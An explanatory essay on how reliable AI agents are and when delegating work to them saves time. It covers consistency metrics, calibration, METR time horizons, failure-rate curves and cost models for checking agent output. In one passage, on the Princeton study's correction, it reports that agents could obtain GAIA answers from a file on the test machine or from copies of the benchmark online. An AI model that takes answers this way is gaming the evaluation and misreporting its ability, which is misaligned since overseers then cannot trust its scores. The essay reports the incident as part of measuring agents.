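The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and ran every task five times. The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. Neither benchmark tests whether a maintainer would merge a code change.

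Over the two years of releases, accuracy (the average success rate) rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. When a task was repeated, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Most recovered well when tools failed, but some did markedly worse when a request was reworded.

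These results are from the final version of the study, which corrects a mistake in the first. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task whose runs did not all end the same way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one whose runs split almost evenly between success and failure. Under the corrected formula, four out of five scores 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could get the answers to GAIA questions from a file on the test machine or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and they blocked access to both.

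The headline comparison partly reflects how the researchers built the score. A third of the score is robustness, which compares each agent only with itself, so even the least accurate agent on the tracker gets 0.92 for it. That leaves little room for improvement, so robustness was bound to improve more slowly than accuracy. The separate metrics are more informative than the total, and the predictability metrics matter most to someone deciding what to check.

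### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. They then assessed the answers in two ways.

Calibration is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. An agent that reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred tasks is well calibrated if it gets about 80 right. Discrimination is whether the agent gives higher confidence to the tasks it got right than to the ones it got wrong. The discrimination score is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

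Calibration helps a user decide how many results to check, and discrimination helps them decide which ones. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. Suppose it does 100 tasks, gets 80 right, and reports 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but a user with time to check 20 results can't tell which to pick, and checking 20 at random will catch only about four of the 20 failures. Now suppose another agent reports 99% confidence on each of its 80 successes and 95% on each of its 20 failures. It is badly overconfident, but a user who checks the 20 results with the lowest confidence will catch every failure.

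Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, the ability to separate right results from wrong ones by confidence, had generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low base. Most models were still no better than chance there, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to pick out their failures, but it had not improved noticeably and had got worse in some of the newest models. Overall discrimination scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75.

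The tracker also gives a Brier score, which combines the two qualities. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An agent with 80% accuracy that reported 80% confidence on every task would score 0.84. The three most accurate agents on the tracker, all at 79% or 80%, scored 0.80 or 0.81. Their users would have made slightly better predictions by assuming an 80% chance of success every time than by relying on the agents' reported confidence.

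A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of unpublished papers, objected that a model's self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most users can't see inside a commercial model, so the only practical method is to ask the model how confident it is.

Users can also run the task several times, at greater cost, and see whether the runs agree. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested this with four models over 8,000 runs. On tasks where an agent followed at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% where it followed four or more. Part of this gap exists because hard tasks produce both disagreement and errors. Among easy tasks, it shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Google's Gemini model and vanished for Anthropic's Claude. Disagreement can still help users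 decide what to check, since hard tasks deserve a closer look anyway.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts were pointing. In its fast mode, Gemini gave fully uniform answers in 96% of trials but was right only 43% of the time. Rerunning a task will catch mistakes an agent makes only some of the time, but not those it makes every time.

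### Separating inconsistency from luck

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models. A success rate based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. In a comparison based on a few runs, an apparent improvement of two or three points between versions of an agent may therefore be noise.

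One statistic that separates the erratic agent from the steady one is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Results vary partly because some tasks are harder than others and partly because the agent does differently on the same task from run to run. The ICC is the first kind of variation as a share of the total:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task. It is 0 for an erratic agent and 1 for a steady one. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents that are both right 73% of the time but have ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30, and it treats anything below 0.5 as poor. A reliable estimate takes 8 to 16 runs per task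 for questions that require finding and combining documents, and at least 32 for complex reasoning. If the tasks are all about equally hard, results vary little between them and even a fairly consistent agent gets a low score, so ICCs are comparable only on the same set of tasks.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) presents formal hypothesis tests for consistency. The simpler test assumes the agent is perfectly consistent, scores the similarity of each pair of outputs from 0 to 1, and rejects the assumption if the average score is too far below 1. The size of the shortfall is more useful than the verdict, because a single real disagreement already disproves perfect consistency.

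Their other test compares the sequences of actions in a group of runs on the original task with those in a group of runs on an altered version. It checks whether the sequences differ more between the two groups than within each group. This can reveal that an agent has changed its approach even if it still gets the right answer.

They found that agents that coped well with reworded instructions often failed when the task's surroundings changed. Their changes were larger than those in the Princeton study, which mostly altered names and formats, and this may explain why the results look opposite. In one, the agent had to fetch a bug's description from an issue tracker instead of being given it.

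### Does consistency come with accuracy?

One could argue that consistency may not need to be measured separately, because better agents will also be more consistent. An agent that always succeeds gets the same outcome every time.

Average accuracy is a good guide to consistency only when it is very high. For a given average, pass^k (the chance that all k runs of a task succeed) is lowest for an erratic agent, which is equally likely to fail on any task, and highest for a steady one, which succeeds or fails on the same tasks every time. At 80% accuracy, the chance that all five runs succeed can be anywhere from 33% to 80%. At 99%, it must be between 95% and 99%, so the difference between the two agents hardly matters for most work.

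Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit but say that current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the reliability needed for unattended, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. They concede that a straight line through their data would reach 100% reliability within three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

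The tracker allows a rough test below that threshold. Outcome consistency is 0.80 for the least accurate agent, which succeeds only 16.7% of the time. It is 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73 for three agents with about 50% accuracy, and 0.81 to 0.87 for the four most accurate. The metric is high at both ends because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. The Princeton researchers found that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. But some of the smaller models may be consistent because they fail every time.

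The ICC largely removes this effect, and it can be estimated from the published scores. For the agent with 80% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.85, the variance within tasks is about 0.047 after correcting for having only five runs. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. About 71% of the total variance is therefore between tasks, which gives an ICC of 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.64 to 0.76 for the four most accurate agents and 0.44 to 0.66 for the other eleven. These values are approximate because the tracker's scores appear to combine the two benchmarks.

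So more accurate agents seem to be more consistent, even allowing for the arithmetic. Mustahsan and colleagues found the same when they compared two OpenAI models that could search the web. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with an ICC of 0.63. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that more accurate models were generally more likely to answer every rewording of a question correctly, though even the strongest missed some.

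However, accuracy and consistency are only loosely linked. On the tracker, an agent with 53% accuracy has a slightly higher estimated ICC than one with 79%. A team choosing between agents with similar success rates still has to run its own recurring tasks several times to find out which agent can work unsupervised.

There is much less evidence that more accurate agents are better at discrimination, which means telling their own successes from their failures. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54 on discrimination, which is barely better than chance and the same as an agent that succeeds 28% of the time.

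## How success falls as tasks get longer

The longer a task is, the more chances an agent has to make a mistake. In the simplest model, a task is a chain of n steps, every step has the same probability q of success, and a single error ruins the result. The task then succeeds with probability qⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 90% of ten-step tasks, about 49% of 70-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises success at 70 steps to 93%, and raises the length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to nearly 700.

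One way real agents differ from this model is that they notice and fix some of their errors. An agent that runs the tests, sees a failure and corrects it loses a few minutes but can still complete the task. If it fixes four out of five errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and it completes 87% of 70-step tasks.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and failures are not independent. An agent that misreads the request at the start may take twenty wrong steps because of that one mistake. For a given average error rate, this clustering raises the share of tasks that succeed, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs and more of the other runs have none.

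Agents can't be counted on to recover from errors, though. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, found that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered after making one.

### How METR measures a time horizon

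Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents because two agents can take very different numbers of steps to do the same task. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and suggested that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single one.

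METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures task length and agent success. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts, an average that one very slow attempt can't dominate. The agent tries each task six times, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating.

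METR next fits a curve that relates human time t to the agent's probability of success p. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds drop each time the task doubles in length. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80% success.

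*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, relays METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes. Those two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. Each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers,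 so a developer who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task much faster.

Some of the human times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with this uncertainty included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The rate of growth is therefore much better established than the horizon of any one model.

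A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's does.

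### The November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's task set had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took a person eight hours or more, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Its January estimate for models released since 2023 was 4.3 months (131 days), so growth has, if anything, sped up.

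In the same update, the models did worse on work that a computer can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers rate them. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

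One likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results. Judging those results is easy when a program can check the answer immediately, but hard when success is vague or takes months to show, as with the choice of a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

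Some of the shortfall may also arise because METR's researchers judged the evaluations, whereas a program scores the coding tasks, and work can pass a program's checks without being acceptable to a person. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but someone who delegates a market analysis or a design decision has little reason to expect a 27-hour horizon.

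### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simpler account of METR's early data. In Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the step model with minutes of human time in place of steps, and it makes success decay like a radioactive substance:

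p(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

T₅₀, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. It acts as a half-life, so the agent succeeds on 25% of tasks twice that long and 12.5% of tasks three times that long. An agent that has worked for ten hours without failing is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first.

With T₅₀ at 27 hours, the formula gives 80% success at 8.7 hours and 99% at about 23 minutes. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and are probably too generous. For GPT-5, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. For OpenAI's o3, which has a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, it gives 30 minutes, but METR's figure was 20.

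METR reads its 80% figures off its fitted curve, so this comparison is between two curves. Gus Hamilton's reanalysis of METR's data is better evidence, and it changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now thinks the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. If so, agents do worse than the half-life model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

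Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ)

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and declines if κ is below 1. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of what agents cost, gives Hamilton's values of κ as roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. METR's two figures for GPT-5 imply a κ of 0.67, and those for o3 imply 0.74, both within the range for leading models. A declining failure rate therefore fits better than a constant one.

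The choice of curve has little effect on the 80% horizon but a large effect on the 99% horizon. The table applies each curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last row uses METR's type of curve and assumes that success falls as steeply with each doubling of task length as it did for GPT-5.

| Curve | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success | Success on 54-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
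| Constant failure rate (Ord) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 25% |
| Declining failure rate, κ = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 27% |
| Declining failure rate, κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% |
| METR's curve with GPT-5's slope | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes | 36% |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a faulty scorer that rejects correct answers, even a perfect agent can't get above 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. Hamilton's finding that κ doesn't depend on the size of the model is consistent with this, because it means a better model stretches the whole curve without changing its shape.

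A declining failure rate doesn't necessarily contradict *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, where agents got worse as they went along, because Hamilton and Ord infer the rate by comparing tasks of different lengths and don't measure how it changes within a run. Suppose an agent makes a fatal error on 0.2% of steps in half of its tasks and on 5% of steps in the other half. It completes 45% of 70-step tasks. A constant rate that matches this figure would predict 89% at 10 steps and 20% at 140, but the agent manages 79% and 38%. It fails early on most of the tasks it is bad at, so nearly all its successes on longer tasks come from the kind it is good at. The failure rate therefore appears to decline even though the agent never gets better during a task. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of tasks and always failed on another third, which suggests that real agents face such a mixture.

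For a user, the kind of task can matter as much as its length. An agent may be more likely to succeed at a long task of a kind it has handled well before than at a short one of a kind it often gets wrong.

### Repeated attempts at short and long tasks

METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared three kinds of work: software engineering, web research and document processing. They wrote 396 tasks, with equal numbers in each of four lengths, and had ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) attempt every task three times. The success rates of three of the models show how much the decline varied:

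| Estimated human time | Average of ten models | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3 30B | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 93.9% | 75.8% | 53.5% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 93.9% | 47.5% | 12.1% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 81.8% | 22.2% | 12.1% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 82.8% | 34.3% | 8.1% |

The decline was concentrated in software. On a score that gives partial credit for finished subtasks, the models' average for software fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. Web research fell from 0.80 to 0.63, and document processing only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues have a good explanation. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Much of the human time on document tasks goes on reading, so it overstates how difficult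 they are for an agent.

They also conclude that success falls faster than the step model predicts. Their calculation treats a task in the 30-minute-to-2-hour group as four times as long as a short one, so Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, should succeed on 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the longer ones. It succeeded on 22.2%. But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted on those tasks, some by a wide margin. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, where the prediction is the square of the short-task rate, five did worse than predicted, four did better, and GLM-4.5 Air matched the prediction almost exactly. For four of the five that did worse, success fell sharply at first and then more slowly, as it would if the failure rate declined during a task.

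Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep falls to agents that go wrong and stay wrong. This can't be the full explanation, because the step model already counts a task as lost at the first error. The longer tasks may be harder from the start. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it finished a single subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and errors have little time to build up before the first subtask is finished.

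Limits on each run may also have lowered success on long tasks. The researchers ended a run when it reached a fixed number of steps or 120,000 tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), and long tasks are more likely to reach these limits. For each of the ten models, giving the agent a scratchpad for notes either hurt performance on long tasks or made no difference.

Longer tasks made the stronger models less predictable. The best four models' success rates varied 2.4 to 2.6 times as much from task to task on long work as on short work, while the weakest models' rates varied less on long work. Most of this variation follows from the formula for the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, though the paper by Khanal and colleagues calls it a sign of capability. The variance is greatest at 50%, so it rises when a model slips from 94% to 83% and falls when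 one drops from 18% to 5%. For MiniMax M2.5, the formula alone gives a ratio of 2.4, compared with the 2.6 that Khanal and colleagues measured.

If MiniMax's three attempts at a task were independent, the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) would fall from 83% on the two shorter groups to 58% on the two longer ones. The fall is smaller to the extent that MiniMax always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others.

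### Rising success on ever longer tasks

The expectation that one person will run many agents rests partly on the premise that success per task is rising, which is clearly true for tasks of a fixed length. An agent that succeeds on half of all 27-hour tasks today would succeed on about 64% of them in 3.6 months and 76% in 7.2 months, if the task length at which it succeeds half the time doubles every 3.6 months and its success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's does. But if users also double the length of the tasks they give it every 3.6 months, its success rate on those tasks will stay at 50%.

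OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents inside the company are taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. Users there are applying only part of the improvement to harder work.

Agents still succeed at such work far less often than one might expect from the 27-hour figure. In a November follow-up, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Based on the curves in the table above, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 83% to 93% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

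In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths at 80% success and found that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on a separate index of capabilities, so the ratios include any errors in that conversion. The companies and METR also judge success and human time differently, and a result that needed one small correction may count as a failure in one setting and never arise in the other. A factor of 33 is too precise, but it is believable that the METR-based estimates are longer than the companies' own. METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge.

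Today's headline length is 27 hours. If the 3.6-month doubling continues and the curves keep their shape, agents will reach a 99% success rate on tasks of that length in about 22 months under Ord's constant rate, 29 months with GPT-5's slope, and three years if κ is 0.6. Until then, a user who needs 99% reliability has to delegate work in pieces measured in minutes.

Splitting a long task into pieces doesn't raise the success rate by itself. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 97.5% of one-hour pieces, but its chance of succeeding on all 27 pieces of a 27-hour task is still 50%. Splitting helps when the user checks each piece before the next one begins. On average, fewer than one of the 27 pieces would then need redoing, but the user has 27 results to check instead of one. Some long tasks are also hard to split. METR deliberately picks tasks that don't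 divide into independent parts, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

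## When delegating saves time, and when checking can be skipped

Splitting a long task into pieces and checking each one catches errors early, but every check takes time. A simple model of human time, in minutes, applied to a task that takes two hours by hand, shows when delegating and checking are each worthwhile.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Time to brief the agent | 10 minutes |
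| c | Time to check the result | 20 minutes |
| H | Time to do the task by hand | 120 minutes |
| p | Chance that the agent succeeds | varies |
| m | Chance that a check misses the fault in a failed result | 20% |
| L | Total loss if a fault gets through, including repairs | 1,200 minutes |

A user who finds a fault discards the result and does the task by hand. The agent's working time doesn't count, because the user can do something else in the meantime. The numbers are invented. Ten minutes for the brief may be optimistic, since it is the low end of Hanson Wang's guess for a one-hour task.

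### When delegating pays

If checks never miss a fault, the user spends s + c minutes on every task and another H minutes on each failure. The average is s + c + (1 − p)H, which is less than H when:

p > (s + c) / H

In the example, delegating saves time if the agent succeeds on more than 25% of tasks. At exactly 25%, briefing the agent and checking its work on four tasks takes two hours, which equals the time saved by the one success.

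In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same formula to OpenAI's benchmark of office work. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's deliverable. If briefing time isn't counted, a model needs a success rate of about 28% to break even. GPT-4o's deliverables beat the expert's only 12.5% of the time, so an expert using it would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. GPT-5's won 39% of the time, which gives 1.12 times the normal speed. Both models are old, and these rates leave out ties. GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the time, which gives about 1.75 times the normal speed.

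Higher success rates can't raise this speed indefinitely. In the two-hour example, an agent that never fails still takes 30 minutes of its user's time, so the user can work at most four times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) puts the limit for GPT-5 on the GDPval tasks at about 3.6 times if an expert reviews every deliverable. OpenAI's announced figure for these tasks, roughly 100 times faster than experts, includes only the model's time. Briefing also limits the gain. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that a user who can tell whether a result is correct may still not know what to ask for.

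Checks do miss faults. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that of 30 agent runs human annotators marked successful, 8 were failures by the paper's own guidelines. That share can't be converted directly into m, because m also depends on how many failures the annotators caught, but it suggests that a miss rate of 20% is plausible.

With imperfect checks, a failure costs H if the user catches it and L if not. Delegating pays when:

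(1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL] < H − s − c

In the example, the average failure now wastes 336 minutes instead of 120, and the success rate needed to break even rises from 25% to about 73%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the one failure in five that the check misses. A more accurate check therefore helps more than a quicker one. Halving the checking time lowers the required success rate only to 70%, while halving the miss rate lowers it to about 61%. If a missed fault wastes ten times as much time, the required rate rises to 96.4%.

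People seldom know how much time a missed fault will take up, but they can calculate how much would cancel the time saved by delegating. Lijo did this for an experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made about 25 more errors per hundred tasks, so GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants working alone made mistakes too, but the cost model assumes that people without AI make none, so it makes delegating look somewhat worse than it is.

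### When checking can be skipped

Without a check, the user spends s minutes on the brief and loses L whenever the agent fails, or s + (1 − p)L on average. A check costs c minutes. If the result is faulty, the check has a 1 − m chance of replacing the loss L with the smaller cost H. Skipping it therefore saves time when:

(1 − p)(1 − m)(L − H) < c

In the example, the agent must succeed more than about 97.7% of the time. A task takes 120 minutes by hand, and the table gives the average human time per task with the agent.

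| Success rate | Delegate and check | Delegate without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 198 minutes | 610 minutes |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 250 minutes |
| 90% | 64 minutes | 130 minutes |
| 95% | 47 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 33 minutes | 22 minutes |

At a 95% success rate, a user who never checks the output still saves 50 minutes compared with doing the work by hand. Skipping checks may therefore feel like a success, although checking would save another 23 minutes.

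If a check takes five minutes instead of 20, the success rate needed for delegating to save time falls to 69%, but the rate needed to justify skipping the check rises to 99.4%. A larger loss from each missed fault raises both rates. If a missed fault wastes 12,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile until the agent succeeds 99.8% of the time.

Factories have used a similar rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the quality expert W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none rule", under which a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later, and otherwise inspect none. One television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were bad,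 and testing them all wasted about $17.76 per television. But the rule assumes that someone tests the finished product before it leaves, and an agent's work may get no later test. A factory that stops inspecting every part also has to check samples often enough to know that quality hasn't changed.

The cost model assumes that every check takes 20 minutes, but people can choose how long to check. In Lijo's version, the user stops when the chance of finding a fault no longer justifies another minute. A user who knows the agent's true error rate then spends less time checking a better agent but lets faults through at the same rate, until the agent is good enough that the user stops checking altogether. Whether the rate stays exactly the same depends on how the chance of finding a fault grows with checking time. Under other assumptions, it stays only roughly the same.

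Users rarely know an agent's success rate precisely enough to apply the 97.7% rule. Lijo calculates that a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below a given limit after N consecutive clean results on the same kind of task, where N is about 3 divided by the limit. For a limit of 2.3%, N is about 130, or about 160 if the checks miss a fifth of the faults. An agent that fails 1% of the time is good enough to leave unchecked, but has only about a 27% chance of completing 130 tasks without a failure. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that even a completed audit stays valid only for months in medical AI and for hours in financial trading.

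Overestimating an agent can lose more time than it saves. Lijo had a Claude model review short briefs containing figures from company filings, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. The reviewer let no errors through when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values set in the experiment, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The reviewer was following values written into its prompt, so the experiment is little evidence of how people behave.

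### Four hard cases

The same formulas lead to very different recommendations for different kinds of work. All the inputs below are illustrative. The miss rate is 20%, except for the rehearsed migration, where it is 2%. Writing the brief takes ten minutes, except for the customer message, where it takes two.

| Task | By hand | Check | Loss from a missed fault | Delegating pays above | Skipping the check pays above |
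|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway prototype | 120 min | 20 min | 150 min | 27% | 27% |
| Database migration | 120 min | 20 min | 12,000 min | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| Migration rehearsed on a copy | 120 min | 60 min | 12,000 min | 86.0% | 99.5% |
| Message to a customer | 10 min | 2 min | 358 min | 92.5% | 99.3% |
| Research summary | 120 min | 90 min | 1,200 min | 90.8% | 90.8% |

A throwaway prototype hardly needs a separate check, because people find its faults by trying it out. The worst likely outcome is half an hour of confusion and then two hours of building it by hand. Skipping the check saves time whenever delegating the prototype does. The risk is that somebody keeps the prototype and uses it as a product without checking it.

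A database migration moves stored data into a new layout, and a fault can corrupt records that other systems depend on. In the example, rehearsing the migration on a copy of the data triples the checking time but catches nearly every fault, so the minimum success rate the agent needs is much lower.

The other way to make the migration safer is to make it easy to reverse. If a backup cuts the loss to 600 minutes, delegating saves time at success rates above 58%, even with only the ordinary 20-minute check. The backup helps only if someone notices the fault before much new data has arrived. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a website where the agent can't write to the live database or publish a page. All of its work arrives as proposed changes for a person to review, so its mistakes stay reversible until a person approves them.

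A message to a customer can't be undone once someone sends it. It is quick to check, and most bad messages do little harm, but a few do a great deal. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures on Patwardhan and colleagues' tasks rated roughly 3% of them catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer. If an ordinary failure loses 60 minutes and 3% of failures lose 10,000 minutes each, the average loss is 358 minutes, and the catastrophic failures account for more than four-fifths of it. Without them, delegating would save time at success rates above 70%, and skipping the check would save time above 95%. A team that estimates its losses from a few dozen ordinary mistakes will probably set both thresholds too low. Princeton's researchers consider a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automated customer service. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common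 violation in their customer service tests.

A research summary is hard to check because the reader has to go back to the sources, which is most of the work of writing it. In the example, if a check takes more than about 79 minutes, delegating and checking is never the best choice, whatever the success rate. Writing the summary by hand is best below a success rate of 90.8%, and delegating without checking and accepting the occasional error is best above it. If one wrong summary in ten is intolerable, the true loss from an error is larger than 1,200 minutes, and writing by hand remains best up to a higher success rate.

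*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested whether users can check only the doubtful parts of the output, using six kinds of document work in finance. When the tools stated no confidence, a person had to review everything. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, reviewing the least confident 49% was usually enough to keep remaining errors to 1%. For summaries, however, the tools' confidence ranked right and wrong claims barely better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.52.

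It is better to ask for a summary that quotes the supporting passage beside each claim, because it is quicker to check. If that cuts the check to 40 minutes, delegating saves time when the success rate is above 79%. The user still has to confirm that the quotations are real, since about 7% of the cited passages in Ahuja's summaries did not appear in the document.

### Retries and many attempts

The calculation so far assumes that the user redoes every failed task by hand, but they could also ask the agent to try again. If checks are perfect and a new attempt takes as long to brief and check as the first, trying again saves time over doing the work by hand when the new attempt has more than a 25% chance of success, the same threshold as in the original calculation. That chance is usually lower than the agent's average success rate, because a task the agent has just failed is more likely to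 be one it always fails.

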